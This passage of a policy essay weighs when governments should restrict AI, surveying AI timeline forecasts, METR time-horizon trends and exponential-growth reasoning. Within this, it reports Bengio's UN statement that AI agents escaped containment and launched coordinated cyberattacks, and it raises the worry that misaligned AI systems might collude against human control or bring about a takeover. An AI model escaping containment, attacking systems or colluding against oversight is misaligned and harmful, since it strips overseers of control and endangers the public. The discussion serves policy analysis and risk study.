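Since Collingridge wrote, late control has often worked better than he feared. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, industrial democracies put millions of polluting cars on the road before cutting their emissions. But the article counts this approach as a success only where the environment did not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, also turned out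 safer than many expected. Engineers achieved this by building in several layers of protection without waiting for accidents to show which ones they needed.

According to the article, risks are harder to manage when their causes are new, when they depend on how people respond, or when the technology is diffuse and hard to define. All of this applies to AI. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and regulators found nuclear power easier to control partly because they had few plants to watch. Restricting training early may therefore be easier than controlling the use of AI after millions of people depend on it.

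### Slow institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace. AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to remove some of these bottlenecks. Their November post builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

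They think that critics who focus on slowing AI's capabilities make the same mistake as the most enthusiastic AI executives, which is to pay too little attention to what happens after someone has built a capable system. They grant that a slower pace can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This could involve patching critical software or screening orders for the DNA needed to make a virus.

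Resilience is attractive to a legislator who doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive, because many of these defences, such as better protection against pandemics, would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. However, the defences take time to build, and a government that wants them ready before AI makes attacks easier must still guess how long it has.

The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly applies less well to harmful uses than to beneficial ones. A hospital has to follow regulations before it uses a new system, but a criminal can ignore them. Slow adoption elsewhere also wouldn't hold back an AI company that used its own models to build better ones. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, seriously and plan to test for it. In their first tests, AI agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected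 the resulting papers. That suggests recursive self-improvement still faces obstacles, although AI can speed up research a great deal without doing all of it.

### Whether a clear warning would come first

Narayanan discussed this problem with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Asterisk magazine, 2025). He argued that AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive, and that this limits how fast it can advance. He also worried that some safety measures make society more fragile. If weak models spread first, people can build defences that improve as the models do. If governments prevent that spread and the restrictions later fail, the first model to spread may be a very powerful one.

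Cotra pointed out that Narayanan was assuming both that defenders would keep up with attackers if they improved their defences step by step and that there would be a clear warning if he was wrong. Narayanan agreed, and added that if no warning came, the most likely reason was that people had not measured the right things.

Cotra doubted the first assumption because powerful AI systems with the wrong goals might work together against human control, so people could not rely on some systems to restrain others. She doubted the second because companies might use AI mainly to speed up their own research. In that case, the outside world would change little for a while, then a great deal within a few years. Narayanan replied that a slow takeoff was "core to my thinking" and that he expected gradual effects outside the companies whatever happened inside them.

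Cotra then asked about a hypothetical trial showing that AI could guide ordinary high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would reveal the danger first, and he preferred controlling the materials to pausing AI. When Cotra asked him to suppose that the first test had shown this, he accepted that some version of a pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and the pause kept the capability from attackers. A pause would not do that if freely available models were just as capable.

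This is close to the trigger-based position, except that Narayanan wants much stronger evidence before restricting anything. Cotra asked whether governments should limit open models early so that they could still stop dangerous ones from spreading later. Narayanan saw some value in this but doubted that it outweighed the drawbacks. He thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom because of speculative risks that nobody had quantified.

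### The forecast behind learning first

Someone who wants to learn before restricting AI has to expect that harm will start small, that people will notice it, and that enough time will remain to respond. They can expect this without knowing when advanced AI will arrive, but it is still a forecast about how AI will develop, and it can be wrong just as a predicted date can.

How much we learn from a year without a disaster also depends on timing. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, one such year lowers the chance of a disaster only from 20% to 19%. If a disaster would typically take two years instead of 20, the same year would lower it to 13%. The calculation also assumes that the danger per year stays constant. If only a much more capable model could cause a disaster, a safe year with today's models would be very little evidence that the more capable one would be safe, just as a patient tolerating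 500 mg of a drug does not show that 1,000 mg is safe.

When Cotra asked Narayanan why he expected plenty of warning, he replied that progress is likely to be continuous by default. He also thinks people can make it more continuous by structuring their research properly, and that openness about how AI companies use their own systems is one way to do this. Without continuity, he argues, policymakers would be left with an argument like "aliens might land here tomorrow", which could justify almost any costly precaution. Those who want governments to intervene should therefore point to something observable in the real world.

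The last reply works well against people who argue from mere possibility, but less well against those who point to measurements, because no measurements show aliens getting closer. It also shows only that policy would be difficult without warnings, which does not make warnings any more likely.

Narayanan's second reply is stronger because governments can act on it. He said his views would change substantially if outsiders could look inside AI companies and saw staff handing broad decisions over to AI. He supported transparency rules that would give outsiders this access, and asked why anyone would push for stronger restrictions before securing these lighter ones. METR has since assessed Anthropic, with the company's consent, and its assessment gives outsiders part of this information. A legislator who prefers to learn first should at least require the same access at the other companies, since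 otherwise she is relying on warnings she may never receive.

This year's events support both sides. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. Seven months later, Bengio, who chaired that assessment, told the United Nations that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). These incidents were less severe than the loss of control described in February, so a warning did come before a catastrophe, as Narayanan expected. But Bengio also said that companies were still racing to build more powerful systems. If they continue, the warning will help only if governments can respond before a more serious incident.

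## How precise arrival forecasts are

All four positions depend on some forecast, even if only a guess about whether a warning will come in time. Forecasters mainly survey people who study AI or have a good record of predicting, extend measured trends, or write scenarios that describe in detail how events might unfold. Surveys and trends can give a probability for each year. Scenarios are mainly for testing plans against different futures, although many readers take them as predictions.

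### Asking people

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest surveys of AI researchers, inviting people who had published at the field's leading conferences. They received 738 replies in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They mainly asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (quoted in Ord's essay for Forethought). Each researcher gave several dates or probabilities, and Grace's team combined the answers into one distribution.

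The median moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, so the median wait fell from 38 years to 24. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Ord puts the overall shortening at about 30%. The researchers still disagreed widely, and the combined forecasts have 80% intervals that run from a few years to centuries. The 2023 forecast included a 10% chance that such machines would exist by 2027.

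Sarma and colleagues report that framing a question about the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also cite a study of older predictions, based on limited data, which found that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction. The 24-year wait in the 2023 survey falls within that range, so it may reflect the same habit, though the 38-year wait a year earlier falls outside it.

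Forecasting sites such as Metaculus let anyone make predictions, combine them, and score them once the outcome is known. Metaculus has a strong record on short-term questions. Its median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, then moved to 2049, 2037, and about 2033 by early 2026. Part of the gap between Metaculus and the surveys comes from how the question is defined. A forecasting site needs a test that somebody can check, so its version of AGI is easier to reach than a machine that beats people at everything.

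People who forecast short-term questions well may not forecast AI as well. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts in the same tournament gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But the participants had also spent months discussing AI risk without reaching agreement.

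The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts and published its first results in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The institute also asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, fourteen years before the deadline in the question (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

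Most of these revisions and surprises go in the same direction, which is a sign of a problem. A good forecaster should not be able to predict which way she will next revise her forecast, because if she could, she would revise it now. Over about six years, Metaculus users moved their median forecast 37 years earlier, so they were probably too slow to take in the evidence. Subtracting a few years from the current median to correct for this would have misled a legislator in 2025, when some of the best-known forecasters were moving their dates later.

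### Extending a trend

The trend that forecasters now cite most is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new short ones. METR has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. In its simplest form the curve is

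P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is much shorter when the work must be reliable. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours.

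From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have predicted about 7 hours by November 2026, while a four-month doubling time would have predicted 32. Some researchers already suspected in 2025 that the trend had sped up, and their faster trend matched the results of these 20 months well. This is about the best result trend extrapolation has had in AI.

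The estimated doubling time is also more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

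Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but they are expensive to build and to time people on.

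A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early trend came from this easier range.

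Even people close to the data have trouble forecasting a few months ahead. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she thought this was far too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her January forecast. But METR had changed the tasks since then, so we can't tell whether her correction was a mistake.

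### From a trend to a date

An arrival date also depends on the horizon at which AI becomes dangerous. If the current horizon is H₀, the dangerous one is H₁, and the doubling time D stays constant, the wait is

wait = D × log₂(H₁ / H₀)

The table applies this to METR's 27 hours, with three possible values for the dangerous horizon and the newer and older doubling times.

| Horizon that counts as dangerous | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
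|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 2.9 years | 5.6 years |

The same measurement gives dates from autumn 2027 to mid-2032. Errors in the measurement change the dates less, since even if all of METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates in the first column would move by only about four months.

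Nobody knows which row is right. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helps run the AI Futures Project, had thought an automated coder would require a horizon of three years at 80% reliability. He cut that to one year because a new model impressed him, and shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data and partly because he interpreted the data differently.

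By August the group had become more doubtful about the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate from that. This speedup is closer to what they want to predict, but measuring it relies heavily on engineers' own estimates of how much faster they have become.

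Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon reaches ten working years after 1.9 years instead of 2.9. After three years the formula gives an infinite horizon, meaning AI could do tasks of any length. If progress slows because companies run out of money, electricity or easily checked tasks to train on, even the right-hand column could be too early. The past data fit several of these curves about equally well.

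An older method, which Cotra used in 2020, had the same weakness. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when a developer could afford a comparable amount for training AI. Her median was about 2050, while later versions with newer data, cited by Sarma and colleagues, have central estimates around 2030. Computing power was easier to forecast, since the amount used for the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. But estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it is either necessary or sufficient for AGI.

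A critic can also accept the trend but deny that it is a good guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. One extrapolation from METR's measurements implies that in September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam puts the equivalent for real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

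Some of this gap probably comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's own estimate, which is 27 hours at 50% reliability. Naam also responds to objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some real tasks are impossible, which would lower any measure of reliability. His claim about the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would close the 133-fold gap in a little over two years. If it is growing much more slowly, benchmark results could keep rising quickly while the automation of research stays many years away, and four months of data from one company are not enough to show which is happening.

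Research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, partly supports Naam's doubts. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train models by trial and error. A fourth measure showed no clear acceleration, though there was too little early data to rule it out.

### How fast AI is speeding up its own research

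The evidence that shortened many timelines this November was about the pace of research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study in which METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. After about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

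The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may depend less on training for benchmarks than its competitors' do. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

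Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. Suppose each contributed half of the earlier progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling their work doesn't triple their discoveries. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, discoveries rise with the square root of labour, so tripling them takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows that software may need to improve only two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so her very uncertain estimate is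 about ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

If this speed-up compounds, with each model helping to build a better one sooner, she thinks the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop any large speed-up, but such a shortage could still become serious a little later.

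Forecasters had not expected this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. The AI Futures Project had made its latest forecast less than three months earlier, and even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. Either the models were wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and outsiders can't tell which because of Anthropic's redactions.

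### Scenarios, and how AI 2027 compares with events

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AI forecasts to choose scenarios that are plausible and serious and that nobody has prepared for, then look for decisions that would go badly in them. Military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan in this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is. A regulator could check a proposed law against a future where companies automate AI research in 2027, another where AI needs new ideas and arrives in the 2040s, and a third where capable AI comes soon but changes the economy slowly. The regulator could then see where the law does badly without predicting which future will happen.

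A detailed scenario is very unlikely to come true as written. If it depends on ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The details that make a scenario useful for planning also make it easy to picture, which makes readers more likely to believe it.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, in April 2025. They drew on trends, wargames and expert comments, and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. It was less of a pure planning exercise than most scenarios, because the group said its goal was predictive accuracy. But 2027 was only the most likely single year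 in their forecasts, and their medians were later. Many media outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction, and in November 2025 the group added a note saying it did not know exactly when AGI would be built.

So far the AI 2027 scenario has been too fast on some measures and too slow on others. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, using more data. At the 65% pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

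After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. The two grades measure different things, so a forecast can overestimate progress on the average benchmark and underestimate how much AI helps researchers. That help matters more for what happens next. The group is grading its own work, though it also published the unflattering grade.

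Their new forecast has advanced AI arriving much sooner than their August forecast did. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

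The group used several methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. That range is small, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most of them use METR's estimate or what Anthropic and its staff report about their own speed-up, so if those are wrong, most of the methods will be wrong together. The group published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors.

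Kokotajlo's published forecasts illustrate how much a careful forecaster's dates can move. The rows of this table are only roughly comparable because the milestones differ.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Median 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
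| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

His dates moved later and then earlier again, as we should expect from someone who follows the evidence. But a law designed around any one of them would have needed redesigning within months.

### Broad forecasts and short ones

Ord thinks everyone should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates rather than have a short or long timeline. In his Forethought essay from earlier this year, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. One of his reasons is that well-informed people with different kinds of expertise disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. The other is that many of those people have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, who already had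 a reputation for short timelines, gave a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The first argument is weaker when experts don't have the same evidence. METR's staff have seen data at Anthropic that the rest of the world hasn't, and someone who has seen the decisive evidence needn't give equal weight to the opinion of someone who hasn't. The argument still applies to everyone else, including most legislators. They have to judge how far to trust people who say they have seen alarming evidence that they can't publish.

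The short forecasts of this November are easier to reconcile with Ord's distribution than they may seem. He gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. Suppose someone starts with his forecast, then learns that research speed has doubled, and thinks such a doubling is five times as likely if AI arrives within three years as if it arrives later. Their odds of arrival within three years rise from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, or about 36%. The factor of five is invented, but the example shows that a person with a broad forecast can take strong evidence seriously and still think later arrival more likely.

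Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His statement is more alarming than a short timeline because it implies both that very powerful AI will come soon and that people may lose control of it. It is also harder to use as a forecast, because "high" could mean 15% or 60%, and someone could agree with him about arrival but disagree about takeover.

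Some experts remain sceptical, though their views have shifted too. Sarma and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer. When Ord wrote, Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045. After METR's November update, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Naam and Kapoor both object mainly to extrapolating from checkable tasks to all others, which is also the weakest step in the calculations above.

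### Whether waiting has narrowed the range

Postponing a decision about AI until forecasts improve makes sense only if they are improving. Experts' forecasts do differ by fewer years than they used to. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who points out that before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant AGI in about 10 to 20 years and a long one meant more than 30, if it came this century at all. By the time Ord wrote, many people with long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

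As a ratio, however, the disagreement has grown. When one person expected AGI in 15 years and another expected it in 30, the longer forecast was twice the shorter. Today one forecaster may expect AI to take over AI research in one year, while another expects it to automate remote work in nearly 20. These milestones are not identical, but for a law that takes two years to bring in, the difference between one year and 20 matters far more than the difference between 15 and 30 did.

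Individual forecasts have not become precise either. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028, which leaves a 35% to 65% chance that it comes later or never. By waiting, we have learned much more about whether advanced AI could arrive in the next few years than about when it will arrive. In 2020 a Metaculus user could reasonably have ignored the possibility of AGI within two years, but hardly any serious forecaster would ignore it now.

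Ord expects the uncertainty to last until advanced AI arrives. Forecasters still disagree after this year's new evidence, which gives his view some support. METR's assessment led people who already took early arrival seriously to shorten their timelines sharply. Two weeks later, Naam used data from other companies to argue that the same forecasts were badly wrong. Better access to data could settle part of this dispute fairly soon. If Anthropic published figures like OpenAI's, or if METR could release the evidence it had to leave out, forecasters would at least be arguing about the same data. They would still have to guess how capable a model must be to become dangerous, because that can't be determined by taking more measurements of today's models.

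### Forecasts that assume nobody pauses

Many AI forecasts assume that governments and companies will not hold AI back. In Grace's surveys, researchers had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Other forecasts allow for a slowdown. Users of prediction sites usually forecast when something will actually happen, so they have to account for pauses, wars and anything else that might delay it.

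A forecast that already allows for a possible pause can mislead someone deciding whether to impose one. In an invented case, dangerous AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if nobody intervenes and a 10% chance if governments impose a pause. Forecasters see a 30% chance of a pause, so the overall chance of arrival is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A legislator deciding whether to vote for the pause should start from the 60%. If she uses the 45%, she underestimates the danger of not pausing because forecasters think a pause is possible, and so she has less reason to vote for it.

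Forecasts can also change because forecasters expect a pause. If Congress seemed about to pass a law pausing AI development, the median arrival date on a prediction site might become several years later, and opponents could cite the new date as evidence that advanced AI is too far away to justify a pause. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by publishing separate forecasts with and without a pause.

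A successful pause also makes a forecast hard to grade. Suppose Congress stops frontier training in the spring of 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears that year. The AI Futures Project's forecast would not have failed, because it was conditional on no such halt, but many people would remember it as a false alarm. Forecasters can partly protect themselves by also predicting earlier developments, such as how much AI speeds up research by a given month. If those predictions are accurate up to the day the pause starts, the forecast deserves more trust, even though nobody will be able to check its final date.

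Forecasts can speed up or delay AI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing the most often make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. A company may also spend more because it fears that a competitor will build AGI first, even if its own researchers think AGI is distant. Anyone who treats this spending as independent evidence that AGI will arrive early is partly counting the same forecast twice.

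A legislator who has a forecast that assumes no pause still needs to know how much later AI would arrive if she acted. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how timelines would differ under different policies. Lifland provides an early example by comparing when AI would arrive with and without Amodei's waiting periods. The estimated delay is a few months, and Congress can use that estimate without first agreeing on an arrival year.

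## Why exponential growth makes reactions too early or too late

Many of these forecasts extend an exponential trend, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Some people who want AI restricted argue that it is a mistake to wait for a better forecast, because people can only react to exponential growth too early or too late.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, was making this argument about AI by June 2023, which appears to be its earliest recorded use. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), the interviewer Spencer Greenberg suggested that AI would cause smaller disasters before a catastrophic one, and that people would then act. Leahy replied that people had reacted far too late to COVID-19, even though it was an easy danger to recognise and they had had 20 years of warnings. He said that one can react to an exponential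 only "too early or too late", which he introduced as a saying he likes to use, so it may be older. He also said that by the time nobody could dispute the danger of AI, it would be too late.

Leahy added that people were "already basically too late". That was probably too pessimistic, since in late 2026 many people who share his fears still think a pause could work.

### From pandemics to AI

Public health officials had struggled with the same problem for years. In *Remarks as Delivered at the Pandemic Influenza Leadership Forum*, Leavitt (2007), then US health secretary, told local leaders that everything they did before a pandemic would "seem alarmist" and everything they did after it would "seem inadequate". He did not mention exponential growth, and his warning would apply equally to disasters that do not grow exponentially, such as earthquakes.

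In March 2020, several people linked the problem of when to react to how quickly COVID-19 cases were doubling. New England Complex Systems Institute's *Gradually, then suddenly* calculated that known cases outside China were doubling about every four days, and warned that people struggle to imagine how quickly small numbers can become very large. The institute's founding president, Yaneer Bar-Yam, held an online discussion, "Why It's Better to Panic Early", with the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb. A long post by the entrepreneur Tomas Pueyo, "Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now", drew 18 million views, according to Pulse Uganda's *The exponential power of now*. On 15 March, when the United States had almost 3,000 cases and 57 deaths, the government scientist Anthony Fauci said he would rather be "overly aggressive" and be criticized for overreacting, according to Axios' *Fauci on coronavirus*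 (2020).

Two years later, Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) applied this reasoning to AI. It noted that a pandemic is easiest to stop early, when it is hardest to persuade anyone to lock down a city, since car accidents are still killing more people than the disease. The post asked what signals would show that it was time to pull the plug on AI, and whether they would come too late.

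The blog was responding to an April 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, which warned of a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, or between 2025 and 2029. Other users objected, and the author retracted the post as "rash and ill-conceived". Several of today's forecasts put very powerful AI in that period, so the estimate looks more reasonable now than it did when its author apologised for it.

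### How small the danger looks when it is time to start

The argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when some capability reaches a certain level. The capability doubles every d months, and a policy has a lead time of L months. Legislators must start at least L months before the danger, and the capability will double L/d times while they work. At the last useful moment to start, it has therefore reached only this share of the dangerous level:

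share = 2^(−L/d)

METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If a capability grows at that rate, it doubles 6.7 times in the 24 months a law takes to bring in, so legislators would have to start when the capability was at about 1% of the dangerous level. The table compares this with the older doubling time of seven months, and with a capability that grows in a straight line from zero to the dangerous level over ten years.

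| Lead time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Linear growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 year | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 years | 1% | 9% | 80% |
| 5 years | 0.001% | 0.3% | 50% |

Suppose a law takes two years to put in place, and a legislator starts on it just in time. If the AI capability it addresses grows linearly, she can point out that it is already four-fifths of the way to being dangerous. If the capability doubles every 3.6 months, she has to persuade her colleagues when it is only a hundredth of the way there, and they would probably tell her that she was far too early.

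Taken literally, the saying is false, because there is a right moment to start. People will probably miss it, as they would any deadline that nobody can predict. Exponential growth also makes the right moment look much too early to anyone who judges by the current level.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski imagines a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The stadium is full after 46 minutes. Seven minutes earlier, it is still more than 99% empty, but a spectator who needs seven minutes to get out has to leave by then.

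A spectator who needed only one minute to get out could wait until it was half full. The forum post *Speed is the most important variable in pandemic risk* similarly argues that people should concentrate on reacting quickly to outbreaks because they cannot forecast such complex events. In the table, cutting the lead time from two years to one raises the share from 1% to 10% at the faster pace. Governments that prepare can therefore wait for much stronger evidence before they restrict anything.

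### How long a warning lasts

The length of a warning depends on how many doublings separate the level at which people notice a capability from the level at which it becomes dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. Starting from today's 27 hours, the warning would last about 9.5 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and about 18 months if it doubles every seven. If Congress started today on a law that takes two years to complete, the law would come more than 14 months late at the faster pace and nearly six months late at the slower one. To finish in time at the faster pace, Congress would have had to start when the horizon was about 1.6 hours, some time in 2025.

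Nobody knows whether 167 hours is the right level, but even a large error in the level changes the date surprisingly little. If AI became dangerous only at 167,000 hours, a thousand times higher, it would need about ten more doublings, which would take about 36 months at 3.6 months each. So a legislator who believes AI would have to become a thousand times more capable to do serious harm can conclude that the danger is decades away only if she also expects growth to slow down.

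An error in the doubling time matters more, because the wait changes in direct proportion to it. With a doubling time of seven months, the thousandfold increase would take almost six years. In the three extra years, a legislature could pass a law that takes two years to pass and still have a year left.

Waiting to confirm a trend uses up some of the warning time. Paul Biddinger, an emergency preparedness expert at Harvard, said of outbreaks that "if you wait for big numbers, it will be too late". But Hot Air's *How the world can avoid screwing up the response to COVID-19 again* (2020) notes that two cases that become six and then 18 may grow into thousands or may die out. Biddinger advised looking for a clear, sustained trend from week to week. A government that followed this advice for AI by waiting for three more doublings would wait about 11 months at the current pace.

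Britain's experience with the delta variant of COVID-19 illustrates the difficulty. Scientists sequenced two cases on 20 March 2021, then 18, 60, 186 and 369 in the following four weeks. In the first two weeks, the counts were small enough for anyone to dismiss, and there were too few of them to establish a trend. By 1 May the count was 735, or 12% of all sequenced cases, and it was too late to stop the variant spreading.

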